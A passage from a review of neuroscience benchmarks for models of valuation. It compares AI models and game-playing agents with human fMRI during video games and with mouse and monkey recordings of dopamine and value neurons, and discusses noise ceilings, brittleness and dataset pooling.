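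The result for written reasoning is weaker still. Oota and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.5 that reasons before it answers, and scored how closely its activity resembled brain activity. Across the whole cortex, the score was 0.012 at the end of the reasoning and 0.031 at the end of the answer, but averaging over the whole stretch of reasoning raised its score to 0.036. In the main text, which uses selected voxels, the averaged reasoning still scores well below the answer. The ranking therefore depends on where researchers read the model's activity and which voxels they count.

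### Where the two studies disagree

In both studies, general-purpose models predicted activity in these recordings better than EMPA or DDQN. The size of the advantage differed, from roughly tenfold in *Reason to Play* to about 1.4-fold in Oota and colleagues' corrected whole-cortex comparison with EMPA.

Some of this difference comes from how each study represented the agents as numbers. *Reason to Play* represented EMPA by a long list of numbers encoding its theory, and left out its planning and exploration. Oota and colleagues used eight signals from EMPA, including its surprise, its expected reward and whether it had just changed its theory. For DDQN, they describe features based on the agent's actions, whereas *Reason to Play* used the activity inside its network. An agent's low score therefore partly reflects which features were chosen to represent it. Learning agents can also do better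 in other studies. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* compared three deep Q-networks with brain activity during arcade games and found similarities between the networks' internal features and the brain's.

Instructions made almost no difference in *Reason to Play*, but prompts raised the scores in every area that Oota and colleagues examined, most of all in frontal and motor-planning areas. Scrambled text and requests to describe colours generally helped less than the main prompts, so the presence of text alone does not explain the improvement. The two studies' results can both be true because the methods differed. *Reason to Play* measured the model's activity before it wrote anything and compared different amounts of help. Oota and colleagues measured the activity after the model had written a response, and the prompt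 determined what that response was about.

The best-predicted areas also differed between the studies. They were visual in *Reason to Play*, whereas the whole-cortex scores for the vision-language model in the other study were highest in the supplementary motor area (0.067) and prefrontal areas (0.061), compared with 0.028 in early visual cortex. One likely reason is that Oota and colleagues did not remove the effect of key presses. When a model has just output its next move, its activity may be related to the key the player is about to press, which would help to predict motor areas even if the model had no representation of a goal.

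Neither study provides much evidence on the value regions. Oota and colleagues analysed only the cortical surface, so they have no scores for the striatum or the midbrain. The areas they examined in detail also do not include the ventromedial prefrontal or orbitofrontal cortex. *Reason to Play* groups its scores into six sets of areas, and the striatum is the only value region with its own set.

### Every player takes a different path

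*From Interaction to Abstraction*, a conference abstract from the *Reason to Play* project, describes using brain activity as a benchmark. However, the games lack a noise ceiling, one part of a brain–model benchmark, because nobody has found a valid way to calculate one for them.

An ordinary noise ceiling requires showing the same stimulus more than once, but players create their own stimuli as they play. *Reason to Play* measured how quickly people's games diverged by comparing their sequences of moves from the start of each level. On the first level of Bait, the typical player's sequence was unique after four moves, and 14 of 21 players had a unique sequence by the fifth. On nearly every level of every game, almost all players had unique sequences within 10 to 15 moves. Researchers therefore can't use one person's response to predict another's, the way they can when everyone watches the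 same film.

An ordinary noise ceiling computed from repeated attempts by the same player would be too low. The player knows more on the second attempt, even if they make exactly the same moves. The ceiling would count the effect of that knowledge as noise, although a study of learning is meant to explain that effect.

Without a noise ceiling, researchers cannot tell why the models score 0.10 in visual areas but only 0.04 in frontal areas. The models may be worse at representing what frontal areas do, or the frontal recordings may be noisier. *Reason to Play* attributes such differences largely to noise. More hours of recording per person, as in the Courtois NeuroMod game data, would make the encoding models more precise but would not by themselves provide the repeats needed to estimate a ceiling.

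The researchers propose three changes for future experiments:

- **Replays after mastery.** Players who have won a level several times in a row would play it again a fixed number of times. They would have little left to learn, so differences between attempts would mostly be noise. This gives a ceiling for carrying out a known plan, but not for discovering one.
- **Watching a recording.** After playing, participants would watch a video of their own game or someone else's. Comparing the two sets of responses would help to separate what comes from seeing the game and what comes from playing it. Viewers already know how their own game ends, though, and have nothing to decide.
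- **Corridors and junctions.** Designers would connect the important decisions by long corridors with only one sensible way forward. Everyone in a corridor would see nearly the same thing, which provides repeats, and the junctions would mark the moments of choice.

Corridors are the most useful of these for valuation because they place different players just before the same decision. Two players at a junction might see the same two objects, but perhaps only one of them knows which is the key and which is the enemy.

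### Why the model can't simply play for itself

It is hard to compare a model's planning with a person's by letting the model play, because the model would soon make a different move and from then on be in a game for which there is no brain recording. Even a model that chose the human's move 90% of the time would have only a 12% chance of matching 20 moves in a row. In the study by Oota and colleagues, the models' recommended actions matched the participants' at 18% to 36% of sampled moments, depending on the game, while guessing evenly among the available actions would give 20% to 25%.

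A compromise is to let the model think before every move, record its activity, then replace its choice with the one the person made. The model then follows the person's game but still has to plan. Oota and colleagues did something similar, but each response used only four frames, so their models could not build a theory of the game over several attempts. A fuller version would give the model the complete record of play and its own earlier reasoning.

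The model's plans could still differ from the person's. If the model is heading for the key while the player is running from an enemy, there is no reason to expect its planning activity to match the player's brain activity, even if both plan in the same way. Researchers could score the moments when the two chose the same action separately from the rest. Players have only a few actions available, so many of those matches would be coincidences, and requiring agreement over several moves would be better. That would leave much less data, and *Reason to Play* already needed to average over 21 people to measure its frontal scores precisely.

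## The Courtois NeuroMod game recordings: few people, many hours

Each person in the recordings by Tomov and colleagues played for only 54 minutes. The Courtois NeuroMod project in Montreal uses deep sampling, which means recording a few people for many hours each. Some of its participants played a single video game in the scanner for up to 18 hours.

*CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025) describes the whole collection. Six people, aged 31 to 47 when they joined in 2018, agreed to take part for at least five years. The project now has almost 200 hours of fMRI per person, in 29 sets of recordings that include films, stories, memory tests and video games.

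### Which games, and how many hours

Boyle and colleagues list four sets of game recordings and put the total at 48 hours per person, although not everyone played every game. Two of these sets have led to published comparisons with AI models.

The first is Shinobi III, a 1993 game in which a ninja runs from left to right through each level, fighting enemies. Four people played three of its levels. Courtois NeuroMod's documentation, *Datasets*, lists about ten hours of play per person, but the main study of these recordings used only 5.4 to 7.2 hours per person, after leaving out runs with missing brain data or damaged game logs. The second is Super Mario Bros., in which five people each spent 13 to 18 hours playing 22 of the levels.

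The project is releasing its recordings one set at a time. Anyone can download the released data from four of the six participants, and researchers can register for access to the rest. PennLINC's *Neural Modelling*, a laboratory's catalogue of shared brain data, lists the raw recordings for Shinobi and Mario. Outside the project, Gallant Lab's *Open data sets* includes fMRI recordings of people playing the shooting game Counter-Strike.

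The table compares the two Courtois games with the recordings by Tomov and colleagues and with a separate set of Atari recordings from Dresden.

| Recordings | People | Hours per person | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinobi III (usable data) | 4 | 5.4–7.2 | 25 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 5 | 13–18 | 84 |
| Three Atari games | 23 | 1.75 | 40 |
| Six games with unknown rules | 32 | 0.9 | 29 |

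The Shinobi total is no larger than the others, but it comes from far fewer people. This makes it possible to score a model precisely on one person. In the Mario recordings, the scanner took a measurement every 1.49 seconds, so 15 hours give about 36,000 measurements. If each part of the recording serves once as test data, the encoding score for one brain area in one person has a standard error of roughly 0.005. *Reason to Play* needed all 21 of its participants to reach the same precision. (Both figures are somewhat too low, because successive fMRI measurements are not independent.)

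### One network for each player

Logan Cross and colleagues introduced this approach to studying games in 2021. They trained a deep Q-network to play Atari games, then used its internal activity to predict the brain activity of people playing the same games. The network learned from game points rather than human play, so it was the same for every participant.

In *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models*, Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues (2026) used the Shinobi recordings to train a separate network for each player. Each network received the game's video frames and learned to predict which of 128 button combinations the player was pressing. A memory component let its predictions depend on about the previous second of play.

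The networks correctly predicted their own player's button presses 62% to 68% of the time in sessions held out from training. Networks trained on other players were correct about 35% of the time. Kemtur and colleagues give the chance level as 0.8%, but this is too low a baseline because players spend much of the game running to the right.

The researchers then fed each player's game through the networks and fitted encoding models for 444 brain areas. In the best area, the player's own network explained 35% of the variance. Scores were highest in visual, motor and somatosensory (touch and body position) areas. Cross and colleagues had found the highest scores in much the same areas, with a maximum of 38%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different scanning methods and blurred the data differently.

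Kemtur and colleagues tested whether individual training mattered by comparing each player's own network with whichever of the other three players' networks best imitated that player. The player's own network predicted activity significantly better in 6%, 35%, 37% and 26% of brain areas for the four players. Most of the improvement was in visual, motor and somatosensory areas.

This is good evidence that a personal model can predict a person's brain activity better than someone else's model, but weak evidence about goals. Kemtur and colleagues had expected individual networks to help in the frontal and parietal areas involved in planning, but found no widespread improvement there. They suggest that practice had made the players' actions largely automatic. The players had trained at home for 7 to 27 hours before the scans.

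The improvement in motor areas could also come from better predictions of which buttons the player was about to press. The player's own network predicted brain activity better than button presses alone in about 85% of areas, so its activity must contain other information too. But another player's network also contains such information, so this result doesn't rule out the button-press explanation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the effect of the actual button presses before comparing the player's own network with the other player's.

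Scores in regions below the cortex were poor for all four players, and Kemtur and colleagues note that their fast scanning method gives a weak signal there. The Shinobi recordings are therefore a poor test of how well models match activity in the striatum and midbrain.

### Scores that collapse on new levels

Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026), in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, used the Mario recordings to test how much a network's training contributes to its encoding score. Earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of training from other differences. Cross and colleagues, for example, used all the layers of their game-playing network but only one layer of the vision network they compared it with.

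Paugam and colleagues gave several small networks the same design and the same game frames, but trained them for different tasks. One learned to play the game by trial and error, others learned to imitate individual players, and another learned to reproduce the internal activity of ResNet, a large vision model trained on photographs. They also tested an untrained network with random weights.

On new attempts at familiar levels, the game-playing network scored highest, followed by the imitation networks, the copy of ResNet and the untrained network. The order was consistent, but the differences were less than one percentage point of variance. A review published with *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* estimates that the untrained network already explained 6% or 7%. All the networks also predicted the same areas well. For a given player, the maps of scores from two networks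 had an average correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.62 for the maps of two players.

The researchers had left two of the 22 levels out of all training and fitting. Every model scored much lower on these levels, and the copy of ResNet often did worse than a constant prediction of average activity. Paugam and colleagues call such encoding models brittle.

Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, ran a similar test using the contents of the game console's memory, which are numbers that describe the state of the game at each moment. On familiar levels, these numbers predicted brain activity almost as well as the trained network did, explaining about 30% of the variance in the best areas. On the new levels, the console's memory, the trained network and an untrained network all did much worse. For most players, the drop was larger than any difference between the three.

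Paugam and colleagues think the game's limited graphics explain why an untrained network does so well. Mario's levels reuse a small set of images, so a regression can learn to associate particular combinations of pixels with a jump. This works only while the same combinations keep appearing.

The cause of the collapse is less clear. ResNet and the untrained network were not trained on any Mario level, yet their scores also fell, so network training on the familiar levels cannot fully explain it. Paugam and colleagues acknowledge that the regressions failed to generalize, and one reviewer suggests that the regressions fitted the familiar levels too closely. Another points out that the players kept learning during the experiment while the networks stayed fixed, and that the players had practised the two levels that were new to the networks. There were also only two of these new levels, and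 they gave quite different results.

Paugam and colleagues conclude that good predictions will probably require larger, pretrained models. Their results offer little support for this, because the original ResNet, with about 100 times as many weights as the small networks, did no better than the untrained one. *Reason to Play* provides stronger evidence, since its trained reasoning models far outscored untrained versions on levels left out of the fitting.

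### Deep Q-networks and the value of a position

The Atari recordings come from *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, which reused the method of Cross and colleagues with newer networks. The 23 participants played Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro for 35 minutes each, on separate days. The study compared a basic deep Q-network with the more advanced Ape-X and SEED networks.

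SEED plays the games best and predicted brain activity best in all five sets of areas the researchers examined. Its advantage was largest in parietal and premotor areas, which help turn what a person sees into movements. Unlike the other two networks, SEED has a memory component and receives its latest reward as an input. It also trained on about 40 billion frames of play, compared with 60 million for the basic network, so the study cannot show which of these differences mattered.

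These networks are especially relevant to valuation because a deep Q-network estimates how many future points each action will bring, with later points counting for less. Ape-X and SEED also contain a separate estimate of how good the current position is, whatever the player does next. Researchers could test whether this estimate predicts activity in the striatum after removing the effects of the screen, the button presses and the latest points. The study's five sets of brain areas included none of the value regions.

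### Points are a poor measure of what a player wants

Such a test would still assume that players value points. That assumption is reasonable for the Atari recordings, because participants earned a score-based bonus of about €4 to €16 per game. It is harder to justify for a long adventure game. Kemtur and colleagues note that Shinobi players may favour speed even if it costs them health, or stop collecting certain bonuses and later resume. One of their four players mostly walked and attacked from a distance, while others rushed in with jump kicks and sword strikes. A health bonus could be worth a lot to a cautious player who is close to dying and almost nothing to a fast player at full health, even if it adds the same number of points for both.

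A network that learns by trial and error needs a reward, which the researchers have to choose. Paugam and colleagues rewarded theirs for moving right and gaining points, and penalised it for taking time and losing lives, so the trained network reflects the goals they thought a player should have.

Imitation networks avoid this problem because they learn from the player's own choices. However, Kemtur and colleagues removed the top of the screen, which shows the score, health and ammunition, before giving the frames to their networks. If two moments differ only in the player's health, the network cannot distinguish them, even though the player probably values a risky jump differently when nearly dead.

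The recordings contain enough information for a better measure. The Shinobi files include every button press, each loss of health and the console's memory for each frame. Researchers could look for moments when a player had to choose between speed and safety, then estimate how much health that player would risk to save a second. The method would be similar to estimating loss aversion from gambles. Many hours of play would help, because informative choices may be rare. But four or five people are too few to show how such preferences vary, and they may vary as widely as loss aversion did in the study by Tom and colleagues.

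The project also has a conventional reward task, in which participants guess whether a hidden number is above or below 5. Each participant made about 960 guesses over repeated rounds of the task. The screen showed wins of $1 and losses of 50 cents, but the experimenters did not pay participants any of this money, so it is unclear how much the wins and losses mattered to them.

### From a film competition to a game competition

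The project's film and television recordings became a public test well before its game recordings did. The Algonauts Project (2025) offered €17,000 in prizes for the models that best predicted the brain activity in them. According to *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025), the data came from four people who had each watched nearly 80 hours of film and television. Teams could train on 65 hours, including about 55 hours of the series *Friends*, and had to predict activity in 1,000 brain areas. The project also kept secret two further hours recorded from each person for the competition. Paugam and colleagues report that the best entries explained up to twice as much variance as the organisers' baseline model, with an even larger lead on unfamiliar kinds of film.

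The Algonauts Project has announced a 2027 challenge to predict brain activity while people play a variety of video games, again using recordings from Courtois NeuroMod. It plans to run the challenge from the end of 2026 until summer 2027. The announcement mentions perception, decision-making, behaviour and learning, but not reward or value.

The Mario results suggest that the organisers should test entries on many unfamiliar levels, or on a whole game that the teams have not trained on. They should also publish baseline scores from an untrained network and from the console's memory. Otherwise, a team could get a respectable score without modelling anything about the player.

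The rules also need to specify which inputs a model may receive. The next few seconds of a game, unlike those of a film, depend on what the player decides, so a model that receives them can read off the decision instead of predicting it. A strict rule would give the model only the frames and button presses up to the moment in question.

A noise ceiling will be harder to provide, though a competition can rank entries without one. The project showed some of its films twice, but players take a different path through a game each time, and Kemtur and colleagues could not calculate a ceiling for Shinobi.

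For valuation, the most important decision is which brain areas to score. As with Centaur, a whole-brain average could hide poor predictions in the value regions. The organisers could prevent this by reporting those regions separately, if the newer recordings have a better signal from the striatum than the Shinobi ones.

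## Animal recordings: a brain-wide map in mice, and smaller studies of dopamine and value neurons

Each fMRI voxel averages over many cells, and in some recordings, such as those of the Shinobi players, the signal from the striatum is weak. In animals, researchers can place electrodes beside individual cells and record their electrical pulses (spikes) to the millisecond. The largest public set of these recordings comes from mice that earned the same drop of water for every correct answer. Other laboratories have varied the size, odds or delay of a reward but recorded far fewer cells.

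### One task in twelve laboratories

The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) is a collaboration whose members study one decision task in mice, with the same equipment and procedures. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes its main recordings. Twelve laboratories inserted 699 Neuropixels probes, thin needles with hundreds of recording sites, into the brains of 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas.

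The reported total of 621,733 neurons includes signals that mix several cells. About one in eight, or 75,708, passed strict checks as single, well-isolated neurons.

In the task, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen. The mouse has up to 60 seconds to move it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. A correct turn earns water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The experimenters vary two things:

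- **Contrast.** The patch has one of five contrasts, from 100% down to 0%. At 0% it is invisible, although one side is still correct.
- **The odds of left or right.** After 90 trials with even odds, the patch appears on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials. The odds then reverse without warning.

Mice were correct on 81% of trials overall. They were correct on 59% of trials with an invisible patch because they had learned which side was currently more common.

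These recordings suit a benchmark in ways that the human recordings of valuation do not. Anyone can download them in a standard format. An average session has 645 trials, and each combination of contrast, side and block appears roughly 6 to 50 times, so researchers can estimate a noise ceiling for each neuron. By contrast, the mixed gambles never repeat for the same person, and the two-step task has no true repeats.

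The probes also reached three of the value regions: the orbital part of the frontal cortex, the striatum and the midbrain. However, Meshulam and colleagues did not identify which midbrain cells release dopamine.

### Every correct turn earns the same drop

The reward for a correct turn is always 3 microlitres of water. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (2021), which introduced the task, gives the same amount. The only thing that changes the value of a turn from one trial to the next is therefore how likely it is to be right:

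expected water = 3 µl × probability of being right

Suppose that a mouse is right 95% of the time when the patch is clear and 59% of the time when it is invisible, and that its expectations match these odds. The reward prediction errors follow from the expected water:

| Patch | Expected water | Error after water | Error after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.85 µl | +0.15 µl | −2.85 µl |
| Invisible | 1.77 µl | +1.23 µl | −1.77 µl |

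The task can therefore show whether a neuron responds more to an unexpected reward than to an expected one. But the expected amount of water is always three times the confidence, so the two are perfectly correlated. A model that represents only confidence in the answer would predict these neurons as well as one that represents the expected amount of water.

The changing odds do not solve this problem. In a block that favours the left, the expected reward before the patch appears is 2.4 microlitres of water for a left turn and 0.6 for a right turn. But a model could produce the same pattern by tracking where patches tend to appear, without representing water.

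Contrast also makes the recordings harder to interpret because it affects both the intensity of the stimulus and the mouse's confidence. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) reports that dopamine signals combine stimulus intensity with reward prediction error, in proportions that differ between brain regions. A stronger dopamine response to a high-contrast patch could therefore reflect the patch's intensity, the mouse's confidence or both.

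Neural responses to reward are hard to separate from responses to drinking. Meshulam and colleagues could tell from activity in almost every area whether the mouse had just earned water. In many areas this activity rose and fell about ten times a second, in step with the mouse's licking, and they concluded that movement probably mattered more than the reward itself. A model that represented only licking could therefore score well across much of the brain.

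Researchers can separate reward activity from licking by using a reward that the animal doesn't drink. Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, trained mice to push for a reward of dopamine delivered directly into the brain. Many cells in the cerebellum became active in anticipation and stopped when the dopamine arrived, and many individual cells behaved similarly with water. At least some of the widespread activity around rewards is therefore not due to licking. Another approach, suggested by Meshulam and colleagues, is to compare the same licking movements before and after the animal has drunk its fill.

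The IBL recordings already contain something like this, because the mice drink as they work. In an average session, a mouse earns about 1.6 millilitres of water, nearly 7% of its body weight, so each drop is probably worth less by the end. The mice also became slower and less accurate late in the session. But they may have been tired, and probes can shift in the brain, so a change in a neuron's activity late in a session is weak evidence about value.

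The original plan for the task would have been better for studying valuation. Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017), in *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, proposed changing the relative reward so that one side was more valuable for a block of trials. The final task instead changed how likely the stimulus was to appear on each side.

Varying the amount of water would separate value from confidence. If some correct turns earned 2 microlitres and others 4, a mouse that was certain of the small drop would expect the same amount as a mouse that was 50% sure of the large one. Mice can handle such a task. *Two-dimensional reward evaluation in mice* (2021) found that they combine a reward's volume with its probability when choosing between options. With practice, though, they increasingly seemed to compare volume first and consider probability only afterwards.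 A benchmark would need to check for this, because a mouse that chooses this way is not calculating expected water.

### BrainWideBench: ranking models trained on neural recordings

Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026), in *BrainWideBench*, turned the IBL recordings into a public benchmark in September 2026. Developers train a model on recordings from 126 mice and test it on 13 others. There are three groups of tests:

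- **Behaviour.** The model receives a mouse's neural activity and predicts eight things about the trial, including the contrast of the patch, the direction of the turn, whether the mouse got water, and how fast it was licking.
- **Neural activity.** The model predicts the activity of hidden neurons from others in the same recording, or the last 200 milliseconds of a recording from what came before.
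- **Anatomy.** The model predicts which of ten broad brain regions each neuron belongs to.

For behaviour and neural activity, developers may first adapt the model to each new mouse using part of that mouse's recording. For anatomy, they are not allowed to use any region labels from the test mice.

The table compares the best model pretrained on many mice with the best model trained only on the session in question. The first three rows give accuracy, averaged so that each possible answer counts equally. The last two give the share of deviance explained, which is similar to the share of variance explained but suits spike counts.

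| Prediction | Trained on many mice | Trained on one session |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse got water | 90% | 89% |
| Left or right turn | 69% | 64% |
| Contrast | 27% | 22% |
| Hidden neurons | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Next 200 milliseconds | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Training on many mice improved most predictions, but usually only slightly. Contrast remained difficult to predict, since it had five levels and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

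No model was best at everything. POYO+, a model trained to predict behaviour, had the best average rank for behaviour but scored only about 0.13 on anatomy, on a scale from 0 to 1. NuCLR, which learns a description of each neuron, scored 0.65 on anatomy. Andre and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences in rank, because these depend on which 13 mice are in the test set.

BrainWideBench tests models of neural recordings. POYO+, for example, takes spikes as input and learns from them what the mouse is doing. A brain–model benchmark such as Brain-Score instead tests models that learned a task without any brain data. An AI agent that learned the wheel task from images and rewards could not be evaluated on BrainWideBench, because it does not take spikes as input. A high rank for POYO+ is therefore not evidence that any agent values outcomes as a mouse does.

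The test closest to valuation is predicting whether the mouse got water. Even a simple linear model was 81% accurate, and the mouse's licking probably reveals much of the answer.

Researchers could still reuse much of the work to test agents. They would run an agent through each mouse's trials, replacing the agent's choices with the mouse's, and fit an encoding model for each neuron. BrainWideBench already provides neuron quality ratings and fixed data splits.

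Andre and colleagues first tried training on the start of each session and testing on the end, but all models then predicted neural activity poorly, possibly because the recordings changed over time. They switched to alternating five-minute blocks. A valuation benchmark might need both arrangements, because a mouse's thirst also changes over a session, and some apparent drift in the recordings could reflect a real change in how much the mouse values water.

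The scores for hidden neurons roughly show how predictable a neuron is. But they may be higher than even a perfect agent could reach, because changes in the animal's alertness and movement affect many neurons at once, and the agent has no information about those changes.

### Dopamine cells that expect different amounts

Dopamine studies vary rewards more directly. In 2020, a team from DeepMind and Harvard reanalysed recordings of dopamine cells in the midbrain of mice. In one task, the size of the water reward varied unpredictably, and in another, three cues signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. The recordings and the analysis code are public.

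Among 16 dopamine cells recorded in one mouse, a 5-microlitre drop of water made some fire significantly more than usual and others significantly less. This contradicts the standard theory of reward prediction errors, in which all dopamine cells share one expectation, so a given drop should be either better than expected for all of them or worse than expected for all of them.

The researchers explained this with an idea from AI, distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the range of possible rewards and not just their average. It does this with many separate estimates, some of which respond more to good surprises and others to bad ones. Each estimate settles where its good and bad surprises balance:

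weight on good surprises × average shortfall = weight on bad surprises × average excess

Here the shortfall is how far the estimate lies below the larger rewards, and the excess is how far it lies above the smaller ones. For example, if a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 10 microlitres, three cells with different weights would settle at different expectations:

| Weight on good : bad surprises | Expectation | Response to a 5 µl drop |
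|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 4 µl | fires more |
| 1 : 1 | 6 µl | fires less |
| 3 : 1 | 8 µl | fires less |

The theory also predicts that cells with higher expectations should respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and the recorded cells did. Simulations of the standard theory with added noise did not produce this relationship.

A benchmark built on these cells could therefore distinguish an agent with one estimate of value from an agent with many, as long as it didn't average over the cells. Data from fMRI can't be used for this because each measurement already averages over many cells.

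Other recordings suggest the pattern is not limited to dopamine cells in mice. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found the same link between expectations and responses to surprises in single neurons of the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area near the midline. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2025), Lowet, Zheng and colleagues recorded from the striatum of thirsty mice with Neuropixels probes, looking for information about the spread of rewards.

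### Dopamine cells that discount delays at different rates

Rewards differ in timing as well as size. A modest dopamine response to a cue could indicate a small reward soon or a large one later, and a single number cannot distinguish the two. In June 2025, *Nature* published two studies of how dopamine cells resolve this ambiguity.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded 50 dopamine cells in eight mice. Each of four odours signalled that water would arrive after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). Under nearly all theories, the response to an odour should shrink as the delay grows, and the researchers measured how fast it shrank in each cell.

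The rate varied widely between cells, with discount factors of 0.72 and 0.34 per second in two examples. For the first cell, a reward 3.75 seconds away keeps 0.72^3.75, or about 29%, of its value. For the second, it keeps less than 2%. Because the cells differ, the pattern of responses across them contains information about timing that no single cell provides. Masset and colleagues recovered the approximate delay from the cells' responses to the odour. They did this less well with a model in which all cells had the same discount factor.

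Cells' discount factors in this task also correlated with their discount factors in a second task. Researchers could therefore estimate the discount factors in one task and use them to test a model's predictions in the other. This would be a harder test than predicting more trials from the same task.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, studied the size and delay (0 to 6 seconds) of rewards. They propose that dopamine cells together represent which combinations of size and delay are likely. Sousa (2024), in a doctoral thesis on the same work, adds that this code adapts to the rewards the animal has been getting.

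The evidence for such adaptation in discounting is mixed. When Sousa and colleagues removed the longest delay, the cells' discount factors fell (one-tailed p = 0.04). When they removed the shortest delay, the expected rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). This is compatible with the stable differences that Masset and colleagues found, because all cells could shift while keeping their order. Because the cells may adapt, a benchmark should expose a model to the same range of delays as the animal, much as the mixed gambles require the same range of gains.

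These recordings also contain little data per animal. Sousa and colleagues used light to confirm which cells release dopamine, and identified 43 in six mice over 21 sessions. Twelve of those sessions had only one confirmed cell. Five of the 43 cells had estimated discount factors above 1, which would mean that a later reward is worth more. The likely cause is a lack of data, since three of the five were never recorded in a trial without a delay. Solving this would require testing each cell with more delays, rather than recording more cells.

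### Juice and the monkey orbitofrontal cortex

Dopamine recordings mostly show how cells respond to a promised or delivered reward. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty, 2025) uses existing recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of two macaques to study choices between rewards.

In each trial, a monkey looked at two pictures, one at a time, and pressed a lever to choose one. Each picture was worth between one and five drops of juice, and different pictures could be worth the same amount. The monkeys almost always chose the picture worth more when the difference was two drops or more, but their choices varied when the values were close.

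Rouse and colleagues used 23 sessions, averaging 28 cells and about 630 trials each. If the 25 possible pairs of values came up equally often, each would appear about 25 times per session. That is enough repeats to estimate a noise ceiling, which is unusual among recordings that vary value.

The researchers wanted to know whether a device could read an animal's preferences from its brain. They trained a small neural network to predict the monkey's choice from 600 milliseconds of brain activity around the moment it saw the second picture. The electrodes picked up different cells in each session, so they had to train a new network each time, with only a few hundred trials.

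To get more training data, Rouse and colleagues made synthetic trials by adding small random amounts to the recorded activity. They tested the network only on real trials. When they trained on 20% of a session, or about 126 trials, adding synthetic trials significantly improved the network's predictions of choices. Synthetic trials also helped at 30% and 50% of a session, but made no clear difference at 80%.

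Synthetic trials contain no new information about value. They make the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, but they cannot show how a cell would respond to an offer the monkey never saw. A benchmark could use them to fit encoding models, but not to estimate a noise ceiling or fill gaps in the range of rewards.

The network did better than chance even when both pictures were worth the same amount of juice. Rouse and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it detected trial-to-trial changes in how much the monkey wanted each option. This is possible, but a steady preference for one of two equally rewarded pictures could produce the same result. On the easiest choices, the network was right far less often than the monkeys, so 28 cells do not contain enough information to reproduce even simple preferences.

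Like BrainWideBench, this study trains a network on neural recordings and does not test whether an independent agent resembles the brain. Researchers could use the recordings for such a test by giving an agent the same pairs of pictures and checking whether its internal activity predicts the activity of the orbitofrontal cells better than the number of drops does.

### What pooling the recordings would take

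| Recordings | Animals | Cells | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meshulam and colleagues | 139 mice | 75,708 well-isolated neurons | contrast and odds; reward always 3 µl |
| Masset and colleagues | 8 mice | 50 dopamine cells | delay, four levels |
| Sousa and colleagues | 6 mice | 43 confirmed dopamine cells | size and delay of the reward |
| Rouse and colleagues | 2 monkeys | about 28 per session | 1 to 5 drops of juice for each option |

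The two dopamine studies from 2025 include 93 cells in total, about 0.1% of the number in the IBL map. Converting all these recordings to one file format would help, but would not make them one dataset, because the tasks differ. For example, a session where a monkey compares two pictures has no equivalent of a cell's response to an odour that signals water in 3.75 seconds.

IBL's experience shows that a common dataset requires early coordination. Abbott and colleagues planned for a common task, data format and analysis software before the recordings began. Mice in different laboratories then behaved so similarly that a computer program could not tell from a mouse's performance which laboratory had trained it.

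Neural results were less consistent. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings from ten IBL laboratories that all targeted the same place in the brain. Basic properties such as firing rates agreed across laboratories after quality checks. But the share of neurons that responded to the stimulus or the choice sometimes differed, depending on the brain region and the statistical test.

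This was partly because the probes entered the brain an average of 0.36 millimetres from the planned spot. Researchers can reconstruct each probe's path afterwards, but an error of this size matters more for a small target such as a group of dopamine cells. Banga and colleagues published their quality criteria for other laboratories to use. A pooled valuation dataset would need similar criteria, plus a standard way to confirm which cells release dopamine.

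The most useful new recordings would repeat the IBL task with two or more reward sizes. The laboratories already have the equipment, and the existing map, recorded with constant rewards, would serve as a comparison.

In the meantime, researchers could pool scores instead of recordings. They could run the same agent through the odour tasks, the wheel task and the choice between pictures, and score it separately against each set of cells, using the same rule. No single test would have more data, but an agent that did reasonably well in all three kinds of task would be a more convincing model of value than one that only matched dopamine cells in the odour tasks.

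### From thirsty mice to people

The mouse studies measure value using water rewards for thirsty mice. This makes value easier to measure, because experimenters can control thirst and deliver the reward immediately. People in scanners usually choose between amounts of money they may receive later, and they also value things such as fairness or a finished piece of work. Predicting how a mouse's neurons respond to water doesn't show that a model can predict responses to these other kinds of reward.

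The animals also learn differently from people, who could pick up the rules of the wheel task from a few sentences. Mice in the 2021 study of the task needed an average of 31.5 days and about 20,000 trials to master the full version. After that much practice, an animal may act largely from habit, as the practised Shinobi players may have done. An AI agent that learns by trial and error learns more like the mice than a model that gets the rules as text, as a person would.

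Inputs are a further problem for language models. The wheel task uses images, which many AI models can process, but Masset and colleagues signalled delays with odours, so researchers would have to replace each odour with a word or symbol. If the replacement states the delay, the model does not have to learn what the cue means, which is most of what the mouse had to do.

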